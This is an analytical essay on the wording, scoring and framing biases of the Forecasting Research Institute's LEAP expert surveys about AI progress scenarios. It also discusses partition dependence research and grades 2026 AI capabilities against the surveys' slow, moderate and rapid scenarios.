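Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the survey. Practically all of them will give the same answer. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%, and that someone who gives it 49% should answer 0%. That is correct if the penalty is the size of the error. If the penalty is the square of the error, however, the best answers are 51% and 49%, the same as the forecasters' probabilities. The institute's first way of reporting the answers would have been fine for a question on which the experts will all agree. It went wrong because people will disagree about which AI scenario fits best.

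A reader also can't convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how respondents expected the panel to vote. If *s* is the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid", *a* the share who would choose it if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it if progress were not rapid, the probability is (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). Here is what an expected share of 23% could mean.

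| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would choose it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

All four forecasters would have given LEAP the same answer.

### What respondents thought they were answering

These calculations assume respondents took the question literally, and many probably didn't. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, had urged Bouchard to take its results seriously as evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. During the argument he realised he had misread the question as asking how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. He largely withdrew his advice and called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

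The survey conditions made misreading likely. Titotal notes that the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents had to estimate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, or about eight minutes per question, including writing down reasons. In another case, Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

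If everyone had misread the scenario question as Mathers did, the original report would have been nearly right by accident. It is more likely that the 23% averages different quantities, with some respondents forecasting votes, some the winner and some the future of AI. The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but some respondents may have answered a different one. Their written reasons might show what they were forecasting, because someone predicting votes would probably have mentioned the voters.

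Forecasting a vote share works well when people want to know what experts will think. In its second survey, LEAP asked what percentage of its experts would agree in 2030 that AI systems had various serious limitations, such as making up false information. Readers are unlikely to mistake that forecast for a probability, since they expect experts to disagree.

### Why ask about the panel at all?

Titotal asked the institute why it hadn't just asked experts how likely rapid progress was. One reason was that the institute wants to find out who forecasts well, and people might never agree on a score for a plain probability of rapid progress. A vote gives researchers a number to compare with each forecast.

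An agreed result also lets the institute reward accuracy. LEAP's experts earn about $167 for each survey whatever they predict, and accurate forecasters can also win prizes. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large rewards for the top performers may tempt people to give extreme forecasts. For this question, the prize is more than five years away, so it seems unlikely to make busy experts think harder in 2025. A record of who was right would be useful even without a prize.

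Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, defended a version of the question that asks about the panel as a group. He imagined a stubborn expert called Bob, who will say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario no matter what AI can do. Bob's opinion is therefore not evidence of which scenario came true, but he may still know his colleagues well enough to predict that few of them will agree with him. Asking about the panel lets Bob use this knowledge to make a useful forecast despite his fixed view.

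Titotal replied that a single answer can't separate the two. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the panel will settle on "rapid". They may think rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or they may think the panellists are "monkeys" who will answer at random whatever happens. In the second case, the answer reflects only their view of the panel, not their view of AI.

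### Paying for honesty without an answer

In his replies to Bouchard, Connacher Murphy also cited research on methods for rewarding forecasters when nobody can check their answers. These methods compare each person's answers with other people's. Murphy and colleagues name two that the institute might use, reciprocal scoring and choice matching.

Karger and others proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. In its basic form, organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's typical forecast. If you expect the other group to be well informed and to try hard, your best strategy is to work out the truth, because you expect their forecasts to be close to it. According to Murphy and colleagues, this research found that similar combined expert forecasts turned out to be accurate.

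A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has private evidence that rapid progress has a 60% chance but knows that the other group will say 20%. She gets the best score by saying 20% and withholding her evidence. The LEAP question is better in this respect because the panel will vote after the events of 2026 to 2030, so if rapid progress happens, the voters will have seen it. The institute treats the two as different methods. Murphy and colleagues use "intersubjective" for scores computed from the forecasts themselves, and say that none of the questions in the first three surveys relied on such scores.

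Choice matching asks each person for their own opinion and a prediction of what others will say. Their reward depends partly on how accurate their prediction is, and partly on how accurate the predictions are from everyone who gave the same opinion. People tend to expect those who share their real opinion to see the world as they do, and so to predict well, which gives them a reason to report that opinion.

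The psychologist Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", from 2004, also asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If respondents on average expect 20% to choose "rapid" and 30% do, everyone who chose it gets a bonus. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so someone who thinks progress has been rapid will usually expect more people to choose "rapid" than the rest of the group does.

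Both methods collect people's own opinions and their predictions of what others will say, whereas LEAP's scenario question collected only the predictions. This research gives good reason to ask for predictions, but no reason to leave out people's own opinions.

Titotal proposed asking for both. Respondents would give the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress, the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose each scenario if it came true. The forecaster in the example above would answer 23%, 23% and 90% for the rapid scenario. Readers could then see that she was unsure about AI and fairly confident in the panel. If answering all three questions was too much work, titotal suggested dropping one of the last two.

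Titotal says that both of those questions can be scored. The question about the most common choice can be, because the vote will settle it. The question about agreement is harder to score because it applies only if progress "actually is rapid (by your estimation)", so someone has to decide in 2030 whether it was. If respondents decide for themselves, they can look at the vote and choose the answer that makes their old forecast look best. If the panel decides, the question becomes how large a lead "rapid" will have if it wins, which is worth knowing but isn't what titotal wanted to ask.

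Karger also thought critics were making too much of one question. He said the report had five main findings, each based on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted this but replied that people often quote single findings from long reports, and that they were especially likely to quote this one. Few of the other 17 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole.

### The Economic Effects survey

The institute was already using different wording in its Economic Effects survey, which began in mid-October 2025, about a month before Bouchard's objection, and ran until the end of February 2026. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option" among an imaginary panel of academics, industry experts, economists and policy experts at the end of 2030.

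It was a much bigger task than a LEAP survey and took eight hours on average. Besides the three scenarios, respondents forecast economic growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, and then the effects of six policies. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters $60 an hour. The prizes were for the best written reasons, not for accuracy, so respondents had no direct financial reason to forecast well, even though researchers can use the 2030 vote to grade their forecasts.

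| Group | People invited | Finished the survey | Used in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers | 4,866 | 147 | 121 |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 38 |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | 401 |

Only about 3% of the invited experts finished. Karger and colleagues removed those who didn't meet their criteria, which left 69 economists, 27 people from industry and 25 policy researchers. Among the economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and just two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Compared with everyone invited, the economists who took part were younger and more often European. The results give more weight to people from under-represented regions and levels of experience, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. For example, economists with strong views about AI may have been more willing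 to spend eight hours on the subject.

Respondents had to make their three probabilities add up to 100%, and the researchers contacted people whose answers were inconsistent so that they could fix them. This requirement makes sense for the new question because, apart from ties, exactly one scenario will get the most votes. The three outcomes therefore form a partition, even though the scenarios themselves leave gaps. Researchers can grade the answers with the Brier score, and the forecaster in the example can answer 23% instead of having to choose between 36.1% and 20%.

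Some of the surrounding text was still confusing. The instructions told respondents to consider both how capable AI would be and how much experts might disagree about it, which is good advice for predicting a vote. But the instructions still included a sentence from the LEAP survey asking people to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views", and someone who followed that sentence would ignore the panel.

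Respondents also saw early results from LEAP, where experts had on average expected 29.8% of panellists to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate" and 22.3% "rapid". The survey labelled these figures correctly, but they are a poor guide to each scenario's probability of winning. If the votes fell that way, "moderate" would win, so the correct probability for "rapid" would have been close to zero.

The economists' 14% for rapid progress is therefore an average probability that "rapid" will get the most votes from an imaginary panel. Karger and colleagues usually shorten this to the probability that the rapid scenario will best describe the world in 2030. That is a much smaller change in meaning than the one in the first LEAP report, and the two probabilities may even be equivalent. "Best match" has no definition apart from people's judgment, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a large and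 well-informed panel to get it wrong. The panel could be wrong about a fact, such as whether a robot can unload a dishwasher in any American home. But if the panellists know all the facts and most of them still find the moderate scenario closest, there is no better standard by which to judge their answer.

Counting only the winner ignores how the votes were split. "Moderate" wins whether it gets 95% of the votes or 36%. When the vote is likely to be close, the probability also reflects disagreement about words. A forecaster could know exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still have to give "moderate" and "rapid" 50% each, because she expects the panel to split almost evenly between them.

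### The voters of 2030

Neither wording can guarantee that people in 2030 will read the scenarios as respondents did in 2025, and even in 2025 people read them differently. Connacher Murphy mentioned that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, while Bouchard thought that scenario described something close to human-level AI.

Several standards in the scenarios are tied to 2025 so that they don't shift over time. A novel has to satisfy the publishers of 2025, for example, and a programming job counts as a day's work if it would have taken an experienced person a day in 2025. But "game-changing technologies", from the rapid scenario, has no date attached, and neither does the word "rapid". In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, and according to Scott Alexander, AI had solved one by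 November 2026. People get used to new machines quickly, so by 2030 one panellist may regard such feats as ordinary and keep the word "rapid" for something more spectacular, while another who remembers 2025 well might vote for the rapid scenario.

The result could also depend on who votes. The Economic Effects survey doesn't say how large its imaginary panel is or how many members come from each field. LEAP's first three surveys had 339 experts, of whom 152 were computer scientists or worked in the AI industry and 187 were economists or policy researchers. Suppose 65% of the computer scientists and industry experts choose "rapid" in 2030, 37% of the economists and policy researchers do, and everyone else chooses "moderate". If the four fields count equally, as they do in LEAP's published averages, "rapid" wins with 51%. If each expert has one vote, "rapid" loses with just under 50%, because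 policy researchers are the largest group.

Some of the original voters will be gone by the end of 2030. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, though by only 4% between the second and the third. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year panel, which would end in 2028 unless the institute extends it. Someone will need to bring the members back or recruit replacements to answer a question about their opinions at the end of 2030.

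The institute could learn a lot about these problems before 2030 by asking panellists every year which scenario best matches current AI. If their answers varied widely from year to year while AI improved steadily, the vote would be a poor measure. The institute could also show panellists descriptions of invented worlds and see how often they agree. Murphy said the institute had tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities, but left it out to keep the survey short. As a result, it doesn't know where each respondent thought progress was starting from.

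LEAP's 2026 surveys mostly don't ask for vote shares. In February its panel answered a shortened version of the Economic Effects survey, including the three scenarios, and Karger and colleagues compare these answers with the original survey's, treating both as probabilities. Other surveys that year used the scenarios as assumptions, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

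In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This wording asks for a real probability of an event with a clear outcome. The median expert said 80%, and the median date, assuming it happens, was 2050. The institute's summary puts this result under a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, which again leaves out the condition that the panel must agree, but the text below the heading describes the question correctly.

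A vote on AGI also needs a definition that later panellists can apply, but the summary contains two. In the main text, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI that did better than 95% of lawyers, accountants and programmers, but not the best, could meet the first definition and fail the second.

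## Does the list of options shape the probabilities people give?

The list of answers a question offers can distort people's probabilities, even when the question is well defined. People tend to spread their probability fairly evenly over the options they are given, so dividing the same possibilities differently changes their figures. Psychologists call this partition dependence. The Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI progress but could as easily have described two or five, which might have changed its respondents' figures for the same future.

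### Will Sunday be the hottest day?

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might hear "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day?" and think of two possibilities, yes and no. If they hear "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?", they might think of seven, one for each day. Splitting the probability equally gives Sunday 50% under the first wording and about 14% under the second, although the event is the same. The probability each option gets from an equal split, one divided by the number of options, is called the ignorance prior.

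*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) tested whether such wordings change people's answers. The study asked 94 students about the weather, a women's lacrosse league and the stock market. With the which-one wording, 49% of answers matched the equal split over all the days, teams or stocks, compared with 19% with the yes-or-no wording.

To check whether the which-one wording simply makes any event seem less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked other students for the chance that the week's warmest day would fall between Monday and Friday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so an equal split over days gives 71%, which is above 50%. Students who had been led to think about seven days answered 72% on average, and the others answered 61%. The wording raised the answers this time, as the theory predicted.

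The effect remained when people had some information. Students read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and saw part of a letter describing one applicant, K.T., as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that prompted comparison with the other applicants.

### Do experts make the same mistake?

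In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people who knew more about the subject had a weaker tendency to give each listed option the same probability. Leading decision analysts, whose work includes collecting probabilities from other people, still showed this tendency. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and then adjust too little for what they know.

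They connected this to an older finding about fault trees, branching lists of the ways something can go wrong, such as the reasons a car won't start. When researchers remove some branches, people should move all of the missing probability to "other problems", but they move too little. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) lists car mechanics, lawyers, doctors, restaurant managers and options traders among the professionals who have shown partition dependence. The traders made consistent choices when they knew the odds and showed the bias only when they had to judge the odds themselves.

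Money and competition don't reliably correct the bias either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for it in market prices, where well-informed traders could profit from other people's mistakes. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, they found it in laboratory markets, in markets whose traders worked at major financial institutions, and in nine years of horse-racing data.

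None of these experts were forecasting AI. AI researchers know a lot about current systems, but nobody has seen enough five-year periods of AI progress to learn how often each kind of progress occurs. Expertise probably protects forecasters from the influence of the list less in AI than in fields with plenty of feedback.

### What a larger replication found

The original experiments were small, with 42 to 144 students each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 American adults. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, and the finished paper passed peer review in March 2025.

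The table shows the average answers. The last column gives an estimate of *w*, the share of each answer that comes from the equal split. The estimate is the gap between the two average answers divided by the gap between the two equal splits. It assumes that both groups had the same underlying beliefs.

| Event | Equal split, by wording | Average answer, yes-or-no wording | Average answer, which-one wording | Estimated *w* |
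|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% or 14% | 28% | 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50% or 3% | 20% | 18% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 57% | 67% | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 60% | 48% | 0.31 |

All the gaps are in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM could easily be due to chance, and the lacrosse result passed only one of two statistical tests. Ding and Feldman had told everyone that the league had seven teams. As a result, 41% of people answered close to one in seven even with the yes-or-no wording, which left little room for the other wording to change people's answers.

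The replication also failed to reproduce an effect on choices. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered students either $10 for certain or $50 if a particular stock rose more than the other 29. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the gamble, and 11% did with the other wording. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Some of the original students received what they chose, while nobody in the replication did, so the change in incentives may explain the failure. But the original result was also weak, as it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

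Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's catalogue of replications lists it as "mixed" in the entry *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Of the eleven effect sizes Ding and Feldman compared with the originals, one was consistent, seven were smaller and three were indistinguishable from zero. The editor's recommendation, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), accepts Ding and Feldman's conclusion but notes the weaker effects. The bias seems to be real, but its size varies so much between questions that no one can use a value of *w* from a study of lacrosse to correct a forecast about AI.

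The order of the questions may matter too. People who saw the IBM question first gave an average probability of 22% with the yes-or-no wording and 14% with the other wording. Among people who had already answered other questions, the difference disappeared. Only one of two tests supported the effect in the first group, so the evidence is tentative. If the effect is real, people may pay less attention to how a question divides the possibilities after answering several others.

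### Two formulas for the pull

The simplest model treats a stated probability as a weighted average of the equal split and the person's underlying belief:

stated probability = *w*/*K* + (1 − *w*)*q*,

where *K* is the number of options, *q* is the underlying belief and *w* is the pull of the equal split. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, used a model of this kind.

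Suppose someone believes that rapid AI progress has a 5% chance, and *w* is 0.4. If the options are "rapid" and "not rapid", they will say 0.4/2 + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. With three options they will say 16%, and with five options 11%. Cutting the list from five options to two could thus double the reported chance. With a *w* of 0.15, as for Sunday's weather, the figures for two, three and five options would be 12%, 9% and 7%.

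*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* gives a reason why sensible people might answer this way. In its account, people judge a probability by thinking of a few examples and combining them with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. In a simple version, this assumption counts as one imaginary example of each option. Suppose there are three options, and a forecaster imagines seven futures, none of them with rapid progress. She then has one example of rapid progress out of ten, and says 10%. If she imagines 97 futures, none of them with rapid progress, she says 1%. People who know more can draw on more examples, so the list affects them less.

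Suleymanov's model uses a different formula. It assumes that people want to report something close to their real beliefs but also prefer to remain noncommittal, and that the equal split is the least committal answer available. If an option's underlying probability is *q*, its stated probability is

*q*^λ / (sum of *q*^λ over all the options).

People report exactly what they believe when λ is 1 and the equal split when it is 0. Someone who believes the probabilities are 25% for slow, 70% for moderate and 5% for rapid will report about 30%, 60% and 10% if λ is 0.69.

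Suleymanov tested the formula on an earlier experiment in which people estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The best-fitting value of λ was 0.69 for 308 students at Berkeley but only 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh. With the lower value, the person in the example would report 34%, 43% and 23%. The 23% is for rapid progress and is more than four times their real figure.

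No single λ worked for every list, even among the students. One list had three options: zero to four heads, exactly five, and six to ten. Their true probabilities are 38%, 25% and 38%, but the students gave each very nearly a third. On a list with five options, they exaggerated the differences and gave too much probability to exactly five heads. Suleymanov suggests that people's confidence in their own judgment depends on which events they compare. A correction based on one list may therefore make the answers to another list less accurate.

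The formulas also treat extreme beliefs differently. Under the weighted average, someone who is certain that rapid progress won't happen would still give it a probability of *w*/3 when three options are listed, or 13% if *w* is 0.4. Under Suleymanov's formula, they would give it zero.

### Why does "moderate" get about half?

In the Economic Effects survey, the median probability for moderate progress was close to 50% in nearly every group, including the general public. The median for rapid progress was 10% among all the experts, while the economists' average was 14%. Averages often exceed medians for unlikely events because a few people give very high probabilities and nobody can give one below zero.

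An equal split can't explain these results, because it would give each scenario 33%. Under the weighted average, the pull towards 33% would make the reported probability lower than people's real belief for "moderate" and higher for "rapid".

The 10% median also limits how strong the pull can be. Anyone whose answers follow the weighted average must give rapid progress at least *w*/3. At least half of the experts gave it 10% or less, so their *w* can be at most 0.3, which is below the illustrative value of 0.4. For someone who believes 5% but says 10%, *w* would be about 0.18.

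Respondents may be drawn to the middle of any list, as McKinsey's consultants warn, and the word "moderate" probably adds to the attraction. The coin experiment is some evidence against a general preference for the middle, because students gave "exactly five heads", the middle of three options, a probability of about a third. But those options were plain ranges of numbers, with no attractive label.

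The ignorance prior depends on how people divide the possibilities in their own minds, which needn't match the printed list. A respondent might first ask whether progress will be roughly as expected or not, give each answer 50%, and then split the second 50% equally between "slow" and "rapid". Some people also say 50% when they have no idea. In Ding and Feldman's replication, 9% of those given the which-one wording put Michigan's chance of winning the lacrosse title at between 45% and 55%, although they knew there were seven teams.

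Respondents may also have copied LEAP's earlier averages of 47.9% for "moderate" and 22.3% for "rapid", which they had been shown. These were predicted vote shares, but a busy person could easily have treated them as probabilities. The 50% for "moderate" looks like 47.9% rounded up. Being pulled towards a number one has just seen is called anchoring.

The experts' 10% for "rapid" is well below the displayed average of 22.3%, so most of them apparently didn't copy the whole set of figures. They may still have moved partway towards those figures or towards an equal split. An expert who believed 5% and reported 10% could have gone 18% of the way to the equal split or 29% of the way to the displayed average, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. LEAP's original panellists also averaged 47.9% for "moderate" with no earlier result to copy. Their question was different, about votes, but it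 listed the same three scenarios in the same order.

Finally, people may believe that moderate progress has about a 50% chance. Economists and AI researchers read much of the same evidence, and a scenario written to lie between two more extreme ones should get a large share of the probability if the range was chosen well. Members of the public gave nearly the same median, which is harder to explain because they know far less about AI. Either they share the experts' expectations or something about the question leads both groups to the same number. The agreement between groups is weaker evidence for the 50% figure than it seems, because a flaw in the list would affect all of them.

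### Is the slow scenario slow enough?

The range of scenarios on a list can also influence people's answers. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard argued that the survey's slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. For example, AI resolves most customer complaints, and plans and books a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent. Respondents couldn't choose "none of these". Bouchard wanted a lowest scenario in which AI stagnates until 2031 or improves only a little, and worried that the survey's list would pull answers towards faster progress.

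Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, replied that the phrase "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. He said the question was meant for the middle of the range, other LEAP questions covered the extremes, and more scenarios would have made a long survey longer.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, made a similar defence. He added that respondents had given the slow scenario only 28%, so they didn't seem to regard it as a very high bar. He argued that if the list had badly distorted their views, their answers to LEAP's other questions should show the same distortion or conflict with their answers to this one. He later agreed that the question could have included an option like "progress falling behind all of the three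 scenarios".

Murphy and Tereick are right that the list covers a future with no progress, because "slow" would be the closest match. But Bouchard also objected that the list could influence people's answers. A respondent who sees near-human holiday planning described as "slow" may conclude that experts expect at least that much progress. This can still make stagnation seem unlikely, even to a respondent who knows that it also counts as "slow".

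Tereick's argument from the 28% is weaker. Bouchard pointed out that if 95% had chosen "slow", someone could have said that respondents had seen through the framing, so neither a high figure nor a low one would count as evidence of bias. Measuring the effect of wording requires comparing two versions of a question, and some comparisons have shown very large effects. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations". In another survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

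Those examples don't show that the effect on the AI scenarios is similar in size. The weighted average suggests that the number of options alone matters much less. If the institute had added a fourth option for stagnation, each option's equal share would have fallen from 33% to 25%. With a *w* of 0.3, the probabilities for "moderate" and "rapid" would each have dropped by 2.5 percentage points, and "slow" and "stagnation" together would have gained five. Any larger effect would have to come from the labels or from what the range of options suggests about normal progress.

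Bouchard and Tereick also disagreed about how far AI in 2025 was from the slow scenario. Tereick thought most of the scenario's capabilities were close to what already existed. Bouchard noted that the Metaculus forecast for household robots able to do various chores was mid-2032, while the slow scenario has them making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030.

### An experiment that would settle it

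The institute could find out how much the list affects the probabilities by randomly giving respondents different lists. Murphy wrote in 2025 that LEAP was already testing framing and that the institute would share more about those tests.

A good test would move the range of options up and down, so that each scenario is in the middle of one list and at the end of another. Suppose a group gives stagnation a 10% chance, slow progress 30%, moderate 50%, rapid 8%, and something even faster 2%. The table shows the answers its members would give if they reported these beliefs faithfully, and the answers they would give if they always assigned half to the middle option and a quarter to each of the others.

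| Options on the list | Answers that follow beliefs | Answers that favour the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation, slow, moderate | 10%, 30%, 60% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 40%, 50%, 10% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Moderate, rapid, even faster | 90%, 8%, 2% | 25%, 50%, 25% |

On every list, futures beyond the end of the range count towards the nearest option. The list the institute used can barely distinguish the two explanations, because both predict 50% for "moderate", but the other two lists can distinguish them easily.

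To measure the effect of the labels, other groups could see the original descriptions without the words "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", or in a shuffled order. Only half of each group could see the earlier panel's averages. To test Bouchard's concern about the floor, researchers could add a stagnation option for some respondents and check whether the total for "moderate" and "rapid" fell by more than the few points that an equal split would predict.

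The experiment needs a fairly large sample. Psychologists often measure an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. In the replication, *d* was 0.40 for K.T.'s job offer and 0.25 for Sunday's weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group, which is 100 for the job offer and 256 for the weather. LEAP's first three surveys had 339 experts, enough for three groups of 113. Groups of that size could detect an effect like the one for K.T., and the much larger differences in the table, but would probably miss a small one. The Economic Effects survey could have tested two lists on its 401 members of the public at almost no extra cost, though the results might not apply to experts.

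### Can a survey correct for the list?

Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the influence of the list of options. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and the way the options were divided influenced both. An economist who says "5% to 25%" is more open about uncertainty, but the list may have shifted both ends of the range.

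A more promising method is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each scenario and use the inconsistencies between the answers to correct them. Someone who believes 25% slow, 70% moderate and 5% rapid, with a *w* of 0.4, will be pulled towards 50% on each question and say 35%, 62% and 23%, which add up to 120%. With three questions, the weighted average always produces an excess over 100% equal to half of *w*, so an excess of 20 points means that *w* is 0.4. Subtracting 20 points from each answer and dividing by 0.6 recovers 25%, 70% and 5%.

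The Economic Effects survey made respondents' probabilities add up to 100%, which is sensible for a final answer but removes this clue. An institute could collect separate probabilities first, then a set that adds up to 100%. Any excess over 100% in the separate answers might also have other causes, such as vivid descriptions that make every scenario seem likely, so the calculation could overstate the list's effect.

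Clemen and Ulu based a related correction on the weighted average and reported preliminary evidence that it reduced partition dependence. Suleymanov took a similar approach to the students' estimates of coin tosses. He worked out what they really believed from their yes-or-no answers about each possible number of heads, then used those beliefs to predict their answers to the longer lists. Using these beliefs instead of the true probabilities reduced the typical error from 3.1 to 1.4 percentage points on the list of eleven options and from 2.0 to 1.4 on the list of five, but only from 0.37 to 0.32 on the list of three. For those predictions he still had to fit a separate λ to each list, which can't be done reliably from a survey with only one list of scenarios.

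In long surveys, people's earlier answers can also influence their later ones. Someone partway through an eight-hour survey who has just written 50% for one question may start from 50% on the next. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) presents a correction for online questionnaires that accounts for both this bias and the tendency to divide probability equally among the listed options.

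All these corrections depend on a model of how people distort their beliefs, and researchers have tested them mostly on quantities much simpler than the future of AI. Randomly varying the list people see requires no such model. If people give rapid progress a chance of about 10% whether they see three options or five, readers need not worry about the list. If the answers range from 5% to 20%, the institute should publish the whole range, because a single figure would partly reflect how its staff divided the possible futures into options.

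## What if the world matches parts of several scenarios?

By the end of 2030, AI might do research as well as the rapid scenario describes while household robots still need help with the dishwasher. Even unbiased respondents would have to decide which scenario such a world belongs to.

### Overlap and gaps

A forecaster's honest percentages can total more than 100 if some futures fit two scenarios, or less than 100 if some fit none.

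The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios have one fault or the other, depending on how you read them. If each scenario is a list of minimum abilities, the scenarios overlap. A robot that can fix the plumbing in any home can also load a dishwasher in some of them, so a world that meets the rapid list also meets the moderate and slow lists. Someone who is sure of at least slow progress, and would otherwise give 25% to slow, 50% to moderate and 25% to rapid, would have to give 100%, 75% and 25%.

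The scenarios cover research, software, creative work, customer service, cars and household robots, among other things. With three levels each, these six areas make 729 combinations (3^6). If each scenario is an exact description, only three of those combinations match one scenario in every area.

Some of the other 726 are quite likely. Karger and colleagues analysed the reasons respondents wrote in the Economic Effects survey. When respondents departed from the scenario texts, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, a future that none of the three texts describes.

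A best-match question removes both faults by assigning every future to the closest scenario. But "slow" then has to include stagnation. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes investors losing enthusiasm and private funding for huge new training facilities drying up. If AI hardly improved after that, 2030 would count as "slow", and so would a 2030 in which AI does half of all day-long programming jobs. "Rapid" similarly includes everything from AI that narrowly beats the best freelancers to AI far more capable than any human.

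Someone who gives stagnation and superintelligence a 50% chance each would therefore answer 50% for slow, 0% for moderate and 50% for rapid, even though they expect none of the three descriptions to be accurate. Someone who thinks either the slow or the rapid scenario will happen exactly as written, with equal probability, would give the same answer.

### A rehearsal at the end of 2026

A panel could practise for the 2030 vote by grading each area now.

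Research is the hardest area to grade. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in reality AI had solved a Millennium Problem by November 2026. The moderate and rapid scenarios describe laboratory work, such as better solar cells or tailor-made cancer cures, so a mathematical proof is hard to compare with either. A cautious grader might choose the moderate scenario, but a mathematician could reasonably choose the rapid one.

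At the slow level, AI can do about half of day-long freelance software jobs, and at the moderate level it can do almost all jobs of up to five days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. That is well past the slow level but short of the moderate level, which requires almost always completing jobs of up to about 40 working hours. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike many freelance jobs.

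A robo-taxi reaches the moderate level only if it can drive anywhere in its region, and in any conditions, that a typical human driver could. Today's services keep to particular areas, so self-driving cars are at the slow level. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. Passengers can't easily observe that rate, because people may intervene remotely.

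*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews the evidence on household robots up to February. Folding laundry and tidying were closest to real use. Robots were still unreliable at parts of kitchen cleaning and could not yet handle a dishwasher that was unexpectedly full. Across the tasks reviewed, they typically took three to ten times as long as people. This performance may fall short of even the slow level, but under a best-match rule it counts as slow.

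The last two grades are little more than guesses. Creative work reaches the moderate level when AI can draft a long novel that needs only normal editing. The Economic Effects survey asked respondents about an October 2024 test in which the median participant correctly sorted 60% of pictures into human and AI-made, when guessing would give 50%. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about novels, and the scenarios don't mention pictures. In customer service, the moderate level requires AI that could replace nearly a whole team. Staffing figures can't show whether such AI exists, because they measure adoption rather than what AI can do.

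| Area | Grade at the end of 2026 | Confidence in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Moderate, or rapid if mathematics counts most | Low |
| Software | Slow | Fair |
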